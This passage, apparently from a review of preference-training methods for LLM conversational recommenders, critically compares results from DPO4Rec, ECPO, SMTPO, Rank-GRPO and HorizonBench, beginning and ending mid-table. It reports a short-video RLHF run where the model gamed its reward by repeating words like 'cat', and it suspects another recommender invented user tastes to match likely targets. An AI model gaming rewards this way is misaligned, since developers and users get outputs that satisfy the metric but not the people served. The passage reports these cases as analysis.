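| SMTPO (8B) | 20 retrieved films, with up to five simulated turns | Recall@10 | 0.270 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 250 retrieved films | Hit@10 | 0.271 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | any film in the catalogue | Hit@10 | 0.488 |
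| GPT-2 after SFT | not stated | Hit@5 | 0.423 |
| GPT-2 after PPO | not stated | Hit@5 | 0.560 |

The list of 250 films limited Claude's performance because it contained only 29% of the targets. Another retriever, based on which films people like together, raised that share to 49%, and Claude's NDCG@10 rose by 52% with no change to the model.

Yang and colleagues do not say which films their model had to choose from. If the list was short and always included the target, the scores would be unremarkable. With 21 candidates, as in the S-DPO test, random guessing would put the target in the top five 24% of the time. Counting films already mentioned in the conversation as targets would not fully explain the scores, because a program that only repeats those films had a Recall@10 of 0.090 when Kostric and Balog tested it.

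The 56.0 figure therefore can't be compared with SMTPO's 0.270. The rise from 42.3 to 56.0 is still informative if both figures come from the same test, but it doesn't show how this method compares with other recommenders.

### Using a conventional recommender as the judge

A reward can also come from a conventional recommender that has learned from people's past behaviour. *Direct Preference Optimization for LLM-Enhanced Recommendation Systems* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called DPO4Rec, in which a language model reads a user's history and writes ten summaries of their tastes. A conventional recommender ranks items with the help of each summary, and the NDCG of that ranking becomes the summary's score. The highest-scoring summary is then used as the chosen response for DPO, and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

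Scoring summaries by NDCG avoids having to interpret a user's pauses or tone, but the score still depends on past ratings and purchases. It also measures whether a summary helps the ranking, not whether it is true. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes that a user clearly admires Martin Scorsese, then adds that he is not in the viewing history and that someone of the user's age and academic background may appreciate him. The reward would discourage this guess only if it made the ranking worse.

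DPO4Rec's improvements were small, and most of the gain was possible without preference training. On Amazon books, one conventional recommender had an NDCG@5 of 0.659 by itself. It reached 0.695 with summaries from KAR, an earlier method without DPO, and 0.702 with DPO4Rec. On MovieLens, the three scores were 0.776, 0.782 and 0.785. Sun and colleagues did not test DPO4Rec in conversation or with live users.

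### Live tests on large platforms

Large platforms can use observed behaviour and test the result on users. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, worked on a short-video service with billions of users. In their system, a language model proposes a new interest based on two of a viewer's existing ones, and a conventional recommender then finds videos on that topic.

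The first attempt used RLHF with a reward based on behaviour such as clicks and viewing time. After 5,000 steps, the share of outputs in the correct format had fallen from over 99% to 2%, and the model was exploiting the reward by repeatedly proposing high-reward words such as "cat" and "toys".

The model that proposes interests was then no longer trained with the reward. Instead, a separate model learned from user behaviour to score the proposals. The system generates about five times as many proposals as before and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Many of these are topics the viewer has never explored, so the platform also learns from clicks on things it would not otherwise have shown them.

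Wang and colleagues also pooled the behaviour of all viewers with the same two interests. Pooling averages out accidents, such as one viewer leaving a video running, but it does not remove biases that most viewers share, such as clicking on lurid pictures. It also ignores differences between people with the same two interests. In the live test, the new system increased the rate at which viewers played the recommended videos. Wang and colleagues describe the result as higher user satisfaction, but they measured satisfaction by watch activity and the number of active users.

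*Align³GR* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025), developed at Kuaishou, another short-video company, sorts behaviour into three levels. Items the user liked or bought count as liked, items shown but not clicked as neutral, and items the user explicitly disliked as disliked. DPO first trains the model to prefer liked items to disliked ones, then liked items to neutral ones. Neutral items are better evidence than random negatives because they appeared on the user's screen, although the user may not have noticed them.

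The live test covered more than 40 million users of an advertising platform over several weeks. Revenue rose by 1.4%, compared with 0.6% for a similar earlier system. Advertising revenue doesn't measure user satisfaction, and because the test compared whole systems, it can't show how much of the increase came from the three levels of feedback.

ByteDance's test is the closest to a conversation. In *ICEBREAKER for Conversational Agents*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to suggest opening questions to people who had opened a chatbot but not typed anything. About 20% of users had been leaving at that point. A reward model predicts whether a user will engage with a suggestion and how many sessions will follow. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the suggestion model to favour lists that score well over lists that score badly.

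In a test lasting more than a month, clicks on the suggestions rose by 9.4%, the number of days people used the chatbot rose by 0.18%, and the share of users who started a conversation rose by 0.13%. The paper's abstract gives the first two as 94.25% and 1.84%, but its results table shows that these are parts per thousand. Clicks may have risen more than conversations because clicks on suggestions start only a small share of conversations, or because most of the extra clicks came from people who would have started one anyway.

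Rewarding engagement also changed what the model suggested. Ordinary DPO on user interactions cut one measure of variety from 29.0 to 12.9. Zheng and colleagues restored it to 28.8 by explicitly rewarding variety. The final suggestions leaned more towards topics that are easy to engage with, such as entertainment and psychology, than users' interests did.

None of these live tests included a question about whether users were satisfied. The number of active days is probably a better sign of satisfaction than clicks, because people tend to return to something useful, but they also return out of habit.

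### Reasons in the user's own words

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* that recommenders should learn from reviews and comments, because behaviour shows what people did but not why. A customer might keep buying a drink while commenting that it is slightly too sweet. A recommender using only the purchase log would infer that the customer likes the drink and miss the complaint. Someone who keeps disliking horror films may object only to the jump scares, so a system that drops the whole genre could also remove the psychological horror they enjoy.

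The paper distinguishes praise, complaints, facts about the user (being vegetarian, for instance) and overall assessments of an item. It also proposes new measures, such as the share of recommendations that avoid everything the user has said they dislike. If a family objects to frightening films and only one of five suggestions, *Alien*, is frightening, the score is 0.8. Five dull films with nothing frightening in them would score 1, so the paper pairs this measure with another that counts how many of the user's stated wishes the recommendations meet. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

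Ye and colleagues provide a limited test of the idea. Their public datasets did not include clicks or dislikes, so they used a language model to score each review from 1 to 5, then sorted items into the same three levels by score. On Amazon musical instruments, adding this feedback raised Recall@10 from 0.140 to 0.144. But reducing a review to a single score discards the reviewer's reasons, which Zhang and colleagues most want to keep.

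In conversation, users often explain their reactions without being asked. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such feedback in logs of ordinary chatbot use. They tested whether it helps to train a model on what the user said was wrong, such as a lack of clarity, as well as on whether the reaction was good or bad. The extra detail helped on a test of short questions but not on one of longer, more complex questions. A request for a film that is suspenseful, suitable for children and not *2001* may be more like the complex questions.

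## How can a whole conversation be trained?

Before recommending anything, a good recommender might ask the family whether the children scare easily. A reward that counts only successful recommendations gives this question nothing, even if the answer leads to the right film two turns later. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem: how much of a final result does each earlier step deserve? Here is an invented conversation:

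| Turn | Recommender | Family | Reward at that turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | asks whether the children scare easily | says they do | 0 |
| 2 | recommends *Alien* | refuses | 0 |
| 3 | recommends *Close Encounters* | accepts | 1 |

The question was useful, and *Alien* was a blunder, since the family had just said that the children scare easily. Both earned 0.

### Where the credit can go

The simplest approach scores the whole conversation and gives every reply in it the same label. This conversation ended well, so training would make all three replies more likely, including the recommendation of *Alien*. With enough data, this error shrinks, because mistakes like that one appear more often in conversations that fail.

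Training on whole conversations can take a lot of data. Suppose 60% of conversations succeed if the recommender asks the question and 40% succeed if it doesn't. A developer simulates one conversation of each kind and prefers whichever succeeds. The two outcomes differ only 52% of the time, and in 31% of those cases the conversation without the question is the one that succeeds.

Simulating many continuations makes the comparison more reliable. The developer pauses the conversation at one turn, tries several replies, and simulates the rest of the conversation several times for each. With five continuations per reply, the share of misleading comparisons in the example falls from 31% to 21%. But comparing two replies at a single turn then takes ten simulated conversations, and any quirks of the simulated user affect all ten.

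Having a judge score each reply as it appears takes much less computation than simulating alternative endings, and it gives a label for every turn of a conversation. But the judge scores each reply without seeing how the conversation ends, so it can reward a question that sounds useful even if the answer doesn't help later in the conversation. The value function in PPO also has to estimate future reward from an unfinished conversation.

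### Rewriting the poor replies

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent*, chose to judge each turn. Their method, ECPO, takes its name from a theory in consumer research that people are satisfied when an experience matches what they expected. It trains Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as follows:

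1. A recommender built on GPT-4o mini talks to simulated users on 1,000 tasks. The researchers keep the conversations that ended in the right recommendation, and Llama learns to imitate them through SFT.
2. The fine-tuned Llama talks to simulated users on 500 new tasks. After each reply, the simulated user gives a score out of 5 and a written reason. Flexibility and coherence are worth two points each, and guiding the user is worth one.
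3. When a score falls below a threshold, set at 4 in the main experiments, another language model (the rewriter) receives the reply, the conversation and the reason for the low score. It fixes the fault with limited changes to the reply.
4. DPO trains Llama on the pairs, with the rewritten reply as chosen and the original as rejected.

In an example from Feng and colleagues, a reply loses a point for guidance because the system recommended the wrong item without asking anything first. It loses another point elsewhere and scores 3, so it goes to the rewriter. Unlike ordinary scoring, which shows only that something was wrong, ECPO also gives a written reason that the rewriter can use to correct the reply.

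The simulated user is a program called AILO, which runs on GPT-4o mini. For each dataset, GPT-4o wrote 100 user profiles from real reviews, covering a person's activities, interests, way of speaking and approach to choosing. Some users want a quick answer, while others enjoy a long discussion. At each turn, AILO picks a type of response, such as asking for recommendations, and then writes it.

ECPO mostly avoids the credit assignment problem rather than solving it. A clarifying question receives its guidance point immediately, whether or not the answer helps later. However, AILO has access to the item the user is supposed to want, so it can sometimes detect when a question is leading away from that item.

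### What ECPO improved

The test used 100 tasks from each of three datasets, with up to five turns per conversation. Success means recommending the target item. For the win rate, GPT-4o compared each system's conversations with those of the GPT-4o mini recommender, which has a win rate of 0.50 by definition.

| Model | Books: success | Books: win rate | Games: success | Games: win rate | Yelp: success | Yelp: win rate |
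|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untuned | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| After SFT | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| After ECPO | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Nearly all of the improvement in success came from SFT. ECPO added two successful tasks on books, one on Yelp and none on games, gains small enough to be due to chance. ECPO had little room to improve on books, because the system's searches had found the target in 57 of the 100 tasks and it had already recommended the target in 54. On games, the searches found the target in 61 tasks but the system recommended it in only 41, both before and after ECPO.

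ECPO mainly improved the win rate, which rose by 9 to 16 points. However, GPT-4o judged the conversations on flexibility, coherence and guidance, the same qualities that AILO had scored during training. The increase shows that the training worked as intended, but it is weak evidence that users would find better books.

The paper illustrates the change with two conversations in which the simulated user eventually asks for a story about the immigrant experience. The model trained only with SFT recommended a teachers' guide to anti-bias education, then recommended it again after the user objected. After ECPO, the model asked which age group and tone the user preferred, recommended *The Perks of Being a Wallflower*, asked another question when that didn't fit, and then recommended the target book, *Rosa's Song*.

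Two annotators also compared ECPO's conversations with those of the GPT-4o mini recommender, without knowing which was which. They preferred ECPO's on every measure, most clearly on flexibility and guidance. This is better evidence than GPT-4o's judgment alone, but the comparison didn't include the SFT model, so we can't tell how much of the preference was due to ECPO.

### Why the rival methods did worse

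Feng and colleagues compared ECPO with two other approaches on the same 500 tasks. Methods that labelled whole conversations needed 1,000 simulated conversations and improved the dialogue only a little. Methods that simulated alternative continuations needed 2,500 and made the dialogue worse than it was after SFT. ECPO needed 500, not counting the extra work of scoring and rewriting replies.

The researchers blame the negative result on noise from the simulated users. That is plausible, since a few continuations per reply can easily favour the wrong reply. Another possible reason is that the rival methods could choose only among Llama's own replies, whereas ECPO's chosen replies came from a separate rewriter. If none of Llama's replies was much good, it would have learned little from the best of them, even with perfect labels.

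Another experiment tested whether the turn-by-turn reasons mattered. The researchers studied the SFT model's typical faults and gave the rewriter one set of general instructions for fixing them. The win rate still rose, to 0.54 on books and games and 0.48 on Yelp. But success fell by two to four points compared with SFT, so the general instructions seem to have made the conversation smoother but the recommendations somewhat worse. ECPO's specific reasons avoided that decline, and on Yelp they raised the win rate by a further 15 points.

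The rewriter usually improved the replies. GPT-4o preferred the rewritten reply in 64% of comparisons and the original in 2%. Human annotators preferred the rewritten reply in 80% and the original in 4%, with 20% ties, but these figures add up to 104%, so at least one must be wrong. Rewriting only the worst replies gave the largest gain per example, so a developer with a limited budget might do well to start with those.

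### Training the summary instead

Conversations with real advisers can be much longer than the five turns in these tests. *Refining Text Generation for Realistic Conversational Recommendation via Direct Preference Optimization* (Tajiri and Inaba, 2025) uses recorded video calls in which a Japanese travel agent helps a customer plan a trip. One example has 175 utterances, compared with 14 in a typical film conversation from ReDial. The agent asks about seasons, food and budget long before suggesting a destination.

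In their system, a language model summarises the conversation in pieces and then combines the summaries. It also writes a note on the kind of person each attraction would suit. A smaller model, the score predictor, reads the combined summary, the note and the attraction's description, and predicts whether the agent recommended that attraction.

Summaries and notes can easily leave out the detail that matters. In one example, the customer likes nature and avoids crowds, but the note on the Tokyo Dome, a large stadium, doesn't mention that it gets crowded. The predictor gave the stadium a score of 0.61 when the right score was 0.2.

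To learn to write better summaries, the model writes several for the same conversation. The summary that brings the predictor closest to the right score becomes the chosen output for DPO, and the one that leaves it furthest away becomes the rejected output. The system repeats this for each attraction. A vague summary that makes every attraction look appealing may therefore be chosen for the one the agent recommended but rejected for the others.

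The table shows how often the right attraction appeared in the first one, three or five suggestions. SumRec, the earlier system that Tajiri and Inaba extended, uses the same kinds of text without DPO.

| System | Hit@1 | Hit@3 | Hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only, no DPO | 0.244 | 0.506 | 0.715 |
| SumRec | 0.204 | 0.538 | 0.757 |
| DPO on summaries only | 0.239 | 0.556 | 0.740 |
| DPO on summaries and notes | 0.247 | 0.553 | 0.723 |

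DPO helped most at the top of the list, but SumRec still scored higher at five suggestions, although the paper reports that the new method won at every cut-off. Training the notes as well as the summaries added less than a percentage point at Hit@1 and lowered the other two scores.

Crowdworkers agreed that the summaries had improved, finding the DPO version more useful in 52% of comparisons and SumRec's in 30%. But they preferred SumRec's notes on every criterion, and on conciseness by 72% to 16%. The DPO-trained notes were about 65% longer, and the model still sometimes made up features of a place.

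Training the summary makes credit assignment easier, because the system can score a summary as soon as it writes one. But the system doesn't learn how to conduct the conversation. If the agent never asked about crowds and the customer never mentioned them, the summary can't show whether the customer minds them.

### Comparing outputs in a group

Recent systems mostly use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics. It works much like PPO, with the same clipping and usually a penalty for moving away from the reference model, but it does without a value function. The policy produces several outputs for the same input, and training compares each output's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

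Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every output gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that input.

Xiang and colleagues used GRPO to train SMTPO, the film recommender mentioned earlier. In each of up to five rounds, a simulated user comments on the last list of recommendations, a retriever picks 20 candidates, and the recommender writes out its reasoning and ranks ten of them. Training rewards each list in several ways:

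- The format rewards check that the reasoning has the five required steps, from inferring the user's preference to explaining the recommendation, and that the answer is a proper list.
- The hit reward is 1 if the target film is in the list and 0 otherwise.
- The rank reward is 1 if the target comes first and falls by 0.1 for each place below that in a list of ten.
- The preference reward measures how similar the recommender's account of the user's taste is to a reference description.

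Suppose the recommender produces four lists in the same round. Counting only the hit and rank rewards, GRPO would treat them like this:

| Position of the target | Hit + rank reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.0 | +0.99 |
| 3rd | 1.8 | +0.74 |
| 10th | 1.1 | −0.16 |
| not in the list | 0 | −1.57 |

The list with the target in tenth place becomes slightly less likely even though it contains the right film, because the average list in the group was better.

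Every round in SMTPO ends with a list that can be scored against the target, so the recommender never has to ask a question and wait for a reward. SMTPO trains it to revise its recommendations after comments, but not to decide whether to ask a question or what to ask.

### What the simulated feedback contributes

On the INSPIRED dataset, both training stages helped. The full system's Recall@1 was 0.099. It fell to 0.075 without reinforcement learning and to 0.056 without supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model the reasoning steps and the ranking task. Removing the simulated comments from the retriever's input lowered Recall@1 from 0.099 to 0.072.

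Xiang and colleagues then tested whether the content of the comments mattered. In one test they replaced comments with irrelevant chat. In the other, the simulated user saw the conversation but not the recommendations. These are the Recall@10 scores after each round:

| Simulated user | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal comments | 0.161 | 0.210 | 0.256 | 0.266 | 0.273 |
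| Irrelevant chat | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.185 | 0.178 | 0.181 |
| Cannot see the recommendations | 0.161 | 0.194 | 0.171 | 0.164 | 0.167 |

With irrelevant chat, the score rose in the second round and then stopped improving. The gain was just under a fifth of the usual one, so most of the usual gain depended on the comments' content. But irrelevant chat is probably easy to ignore. Xiang and colleagues worried mainly about plausible mistakes, such as a simulated user asking for comedy when the real user never wanted it, and this test doesn't cover such mistakes.

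At test time, the simulated user receives only the recorded conversation and the latest recommendations, not the target, so no new evidence about the real person enters after the first round. But it was trained partly to predict the target from a conversation and to classify whether a given film was the target, so in effect it works as a second recommender that critiques the first one's list. The higher scores show that the two models made better use of the same evidence than one did, which is useful but different from learning more about a user by talking to them.

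In one of the paper's examples, the recorded seeker likes *Guardians of the Galaxy*, Spider-Man and Iron Man, and agrees to watch the trailer for *The Avengers*. The target is *Joker*, a dark crime drama. In the first round, the recommender infers a taste for superhero action and suggests mostly *Avengers* films. The simulated user then asks for team-ups and epic battles, but the recommender infers a preference for "psychological drama and crime elements". In the next comment, the user again asks for superhero teams, this time with humour. The recommender still infers that the user wants crime dramas and ranks *Joker* first.

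The paper presents this as a growing understanding of the user's taste, although neither the seeker nor the simulated user had mentioned crime. The inferred preference describes *Joker* well but is a poor summary of the conversation. Perhaps the recommender had learned which films tend to be targets in INSPIRED and then described a taste to match. The rewards would encourage that, since they depend on how well the list matches the target and how well the inferred taste matches a reference description, not on whether the user expressed that taste. One example can't show how often this happens, but the standard scores would count each case as a success.

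### Credit within a single list

Credit assignment is also a problem within a single reply. Ordinary GRPO gives a list of 20 films one reward and applies the resulting advantage to every token in the list, so a poor recommendation in fifteenth place gets credit for a good one at the top. Rank-GRPO, from Zhu and colleagues, compares films in the same position across the group of sampled lists.

Suppose the family would enjoy *Close Encounters* and *Planet of the Apes* but not *Alien*, and the model produces two short lists, A and B. With the usual discount for lower positions, A scores 1 and B scores 0.63.

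| Film | Would the family like it? | GRPO advantage | Rank-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| List A, 1st: *Close Encounters* | yes | +1 | +1 |
| List A, 2nd: *Alien* | no | +1 | −1 |
| List B, 1st: *Alien* | no | −1 | −1 |
| List B, 2nd: *Planet of the Apes* | yes | −1 | +1 |

GRPO pushes two of the four films in the wrong direction, while Rank-GRPO pushes all four in the right one. Rank-GRPO also takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each title, so a long title doesn't count for more than a short one.

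Zhu and colleagues tried two ways of assigning credit within a list of recommended films. Shared credit rewards each film partly for the films after it, since earlier titles can influence later ones. Individual credit rewards each film only for itself. With Llama 3.2 3B on film requests from Reddit, Recall@20 was 0.219 with ordinary GRPO, 0.230 with shared credit and 0.237 with individual credit. Individual credit makes sense for a list, where each title depends mainly on the user's request, but in a conversation it would give a clarifying question no credit.

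Their results also help to explain why SFT mattered so much for SMTPO. The value of SFT before reinforcement learning depended heavily on the size of the model, as these Recall@20 scores show:

| Model | SFT only | Rank-GRPO only | SFT, then Rank-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.131 | 0.062 | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.217 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.154 | 0.177 | 0.237 |

Before training, the smallest model almost never recommended a correct film (its Recall@20 was 0.002), so reinforcement learning had few correct recommendations to reinforce. The largest model could already answer some requests, and it gained more from reinforcement learning alone than from SFT alone. All three models did best with SFT and reinforcement learning combined. GPT-4o without further training scored 0.215, about the same as the trained 1B model.

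### Several right answers to one request

A Reddit request in this dataset gets replies from 5.3 people on average, and they rarely name the same films. Rank-GRPO treats each person's reply as a separate training example. If one of five people suggested *Close Encounters*, a list containing it gets the reward for that person's example and nothing for the other four.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that, at the start of reinforcement learning, 85% of the variation in the advantages came from which person's reply was drawn for training. In 55% of comparisons, every list got the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. Their method, ReMaRk, rewards a film if anyone who replied had suggested it, which reduces the share of these comparisons to 12%.

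After 2,000 training steps, ReMaRk raised the Recall@20 of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model from 21.0% to 22.5%, about level with GPT-5.6 used without training. It raised a 9-billion-parameter model from 24.1% to 25.5%. But much of ReMaRk's advantage over Rank-GRPO is speed. It reached Rank-GRPO's level in a quarter to about half as many steps, and when Li and colleagues trained both until neither improved, the gap nearly disappeared for the 2B and 9B models.

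They also trained the 2B model with DPO on the same pooled replies, and it scored more than five points lower than ReMaRk. In this experiment, DPO learned from examples prepared in advance, while ReMaRk scored new lists that the model generated during training. The method can't pool replies in ReDial or INSPIRED, because each seeker had only one human recommender.

### Training the retriever

RAR, a retrieval-augmented system that Yue and colleagues published in April 2026, uses reinforcement learning to train only its small retriever. The language model stays frozen, so it can be a commercial model that the developer cannot train.

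At each recommendation turn, the retriever samples two sets of candidate films, and the language model ranks films using each set. The set that leads to a higher NDCG becomes the chosen output for DPO, and the other becomes the rejected output. These pairs come from the retriever's current behaviour, unlike the fixed pairs that failed in *Rec-R1*.

With GPT-5 mini as the language model, NDCG@10 was higher than with a retriever trained by SFT alone, rising from 0.109 to 0.118 on INSPIRED, from 0.070 to 0.072 on ReDial and from 0.056 to 0.059 on Reddit. In most tests with a smaller Qwen model, GRPO with eight candidate sets did slightly better than DPO with two. Yue and colleagues chose DPO because it kept 98.6% of GRPO's average performance with much less computation.

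Reasoning at length before answering improved GPT-5 mini's results on ReDial and Reddit but lowered them on INSPIRED. Qwen usually did better without it.

RAR and Rank-GRPO suit different catalogues. The Reddit data used for Rank-GRPO covers about 7,400 films, few enough for a small model to memorise, but each new release requires more training. RAR searches a catalogue about 45 times as large, and a new film can be included by adding its description. However, RAR performed poorly on films that hadn't appeared in training, with an NDCG@10 of only 0.0013 on Reddit when using Qwen. The two systems' headline scores don't show which is better, because the catalogues and test cases differ.

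Both systems treat the conversation so far as fixed and improve only the next recommendation. A film suggested now gets no credit if it prompts a useful reaction later.

### One fixed target per user

Feng and colleagues say their task is difficult because user preferences change at every turn. In their experiments, however, each simulated user has the same target throughout the conversation, an item that a real reviewer rated highly. SMTPO also trains and tests against a single target film per conversation. In the notation used earlier, θₜ is constant, and only the system's estimate of it changes.

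A preference revealed gradually can easily look like a change of mind, as in the search for *Rosa's Song*. The simulated user first asked for a book about growing up and finding connection in a new place, and mentioned immigrants only after turning down *The Perks of Being a Wallflower*. The target was *Rosa's Song* from the start, and AILO was revealing it a little at a time.

This kind of training can teach a system to discover a user's taste. It may even make it harder for the system to adapt when that taste changes, because a system trained only on such conversations never needs to discount an old request.

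*Interplay* (2026) uses two separately trained language models to play the user and the recommender, without a predetermined item to recommend. The user model works from a summary of preferences and a list of desired attributes. This allows more than one good answer and makes the conversation less scripted, but a summary that stays the same throughout would still describe a user whose preferences don't change.

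A test of adaptation would need a simulated user whose target changes. A simulated family might ask for something gentle, accept *Close Encounters*, then return once the children are in bed to ask for a film the parents can watch alone. *Alien* would then be a good recommendation, but a system that still gave full weight to "nothing frightening" would miss it. Neither ECPO nor SMTPO included a case like this in training or testing.

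## Can these systems keep up when a user's preferences change?

Suppose a family has asked the same recommender for gentle films every month for two years. One day, in a conversation about moving furniture, a parent mentions that the youngest child has left for university but says nothing about films. The next time the parents ask for a film, should the recommender still leave out frightening films such as *Alien*?

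*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on cases like this, in which an event in a person's life changes a preference without anyone saying so. The test covers personal assistants in general and has no catalogue of items. But unlike the simulated users with one fixed target, its users change in response to events in their lives rather than to the system's own behaviour.

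### How often preferences change

To make their simulated users realistic, Li and colleagues first studied real ones. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys. In each survey, they described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated them on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later, they rated the same six again. The researchers counted an experience as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 planned experiences that went ahead and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this criterion.

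The figure depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 46% with a threshold of two points and 7% with four. Ratings also vary from one survey to the next for no particular reason, and the estimate leaves out the cancelled and delayed events that might have shown how much they vary. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

If the 17.5% estimate is even roughly right, a recommender that assumed new tastes after every piece of news would be wrong most of the time.

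### A test with the outdated preference among the answers

HorizonBench has 360 synthetic users. A program records each user's preferences and how they depend on one another, and it generates life events, each with a 15% chance of changing two to five related preferences. A language model then writes six months of conversation from that record, about 4,300 turns per user. When an event changes a preference, one conversation mentions the event but not the new preference, which later conversations only sometimes reveal. Because the program made the change, the researchers know when it happened and which answer is now right, information that real chat logs don't contain.

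One user, who owns a restaurant in Philadelphia, tells the assistant after a breakup that she finds stories and images comforting. Over the next two months, events including a fire at her restaurant and a heritage award change her recorded preferences, and she now prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a quick boost of confidence, and the model has to choose between five replies. The correct reply gives her three steps for the debate. Another tells an encouraging story, which she would have wanted earlier. The other three use different styles, such as a series of questions.

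Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 models, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. The models averaged 26.3%, and ten scored below the 20% expected from random guessing.

Scores can fall below chance because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They had five language models answer each question without the history, and kept it only if all five were wrong. This removed questions that a model could answer from the wording alone, but it also favoured questions whose right reply language models tend not to choose. Only 9% of the candidates passed. When only three of the five models had to be wrong, average accuracy rose by 12 points. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would fail in ordinary use.

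Comparisons within the test are more informative. When the models answered wrongly, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Accuracy was also 2.7 points lower on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't. Both patterns held for all 25 models.

Still, these effects are small. The models did almost as badly when nothing had changed, so most of their errors must have another cause. How often they chose the outdated answer also depended on which language model had written the conversations. The rate was 38.2% for conversations by o3, but 25.7% for those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for those by Gemini 3 Flash, both close to chance. The gap in accuracy is more consistent evidence, at 2.5 to 2.9 points in all three sets of conversations.

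### Stating the change

A smaller test shows more clearly what goes wrong. Li and colleagues gave 200 questions about changed preferences to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. In one version, they cut each history down to the conversations expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that later expressed the new preference. In another, they also added one sentence in which the user said what they now preferred.

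| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations, with the change stated | 49.0% | 69.0% |

The models had trouble inferring the change in preference from the evidence, rather than finding that evidence in six months of chat. Cutting out the rest of the chat didn't help, but stating the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked nearly as well, so the models were not just matching words.

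People can usually infer a user's new preference from a conversation about a life event. Three annotators read the user's side of the conversation, and in 87% of 60 cases the majority picked the preference that the program had recorded. Their task was easier than the models' because they knew which preference to consider and what it had been before.

Even when the change was stated, GPT-6 Astra was right only about half the time. Some of the remaining errors may come from replies that don't clearly reflect the intended preference. When the two models read one reply at a time and named the preference behind it, they agreed with the benchmark's label for about 82% of replies.

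### Why retrieval did not help

Developers often handle long histories with retrieval. In this test, that meant giving the model only ten past turns, usually those most similar to the current question. Retrieval lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%, depending on how the system chose the turns. It also increased the share of wrong answers that followed the outdated preference, to 37 to 47% among the models tested this way.

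In the family's case, a search for text similar to the new film request finds earlier film requests, which all asked for something gentle. It misses the remark about university because that came up in a conversation about furniture. In HorizonBench, a standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, less than the 22.1% expected from a random draw of the same size.

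Taking notes didn't solve the problem either. With Mem0, a program that extracts memories as conversations arrive, GPT-4.1 scored 19.9%, compared with 19.3% on the full history. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon wrote their own notes from the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any preference that had changed and why. Answering from these notes, they scored 21.5% and 42.0%, worse than when they read the conversations directly. A model writes its notes before it receives the question, so if it misses a change at that point, it loses the evidence for it.

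It's hard to say how much of this carries over to recommenders. About three quarters of the conversations in HorizonBench concern emotional support, storytelling or romance, and the replies often differ more in style than in substance. A film recommender has the harder task of choosing from thousands of items, but it also gets evidence of what users want that these assistants mostly lack, such as parents turning down three cartoons in a row.

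### Forgetting, failing to infer and failing to follow

An outdated recommendation can look like a memory failure when it isn't one. Here are three mistakes the recommender might make with the family:

| What the family has said | What the system does | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In January, that they want nothing frightening | recommends *Alien* in June, though nothing has changed | it forgot a preference |
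| That the youngest has left for university | keeps recommending cartoons | it failed to infer a change |
| That they no longer mind frightening films | still leaves out *Alien* | it failed to follow a stated revision |

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting with a benchmark called RealPref, which has 100 synthetic users with ten preferences each. The users express these preferences in four ways, from a plain statement to hints spread over several sessions. Unrelated chat pads the history to up to about 247,000 tokens. Models did worse as the history grew longer and the hints vaguer. They also struggled to extend a preference to a new area, for instance from cruelty-free cosmetics to environmentally friendly cleaning products.

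RealPref does not score how systems handle changes in preference, so relying on what the user wanted earlier is always correct on that benchmark. A system that never discards an old preference could do well on it and, for the same reason, do badly on HorizonBench.

Guo and colleagues also found that models scored well above chance when choosing between four answers, but much closer to chance when judging one of those answers by itself. The researchers suspect that the models were spotting the odd one out. Despite its side effects, the strict filter in HorizonBench is a defence against this.

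Following a stated revision is a different skill, and models are better at it. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, took problems with checkable answers and turned each into a conversation that ends with the original problem. Along the way the simulated user may reveal a missing detail, revise an earlier one (a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York) or switch to a related task (from finding the restaurant to booking it). These are the results for GPT-5.5, as percentages of problems solved:

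| What happens in the conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stated at once | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
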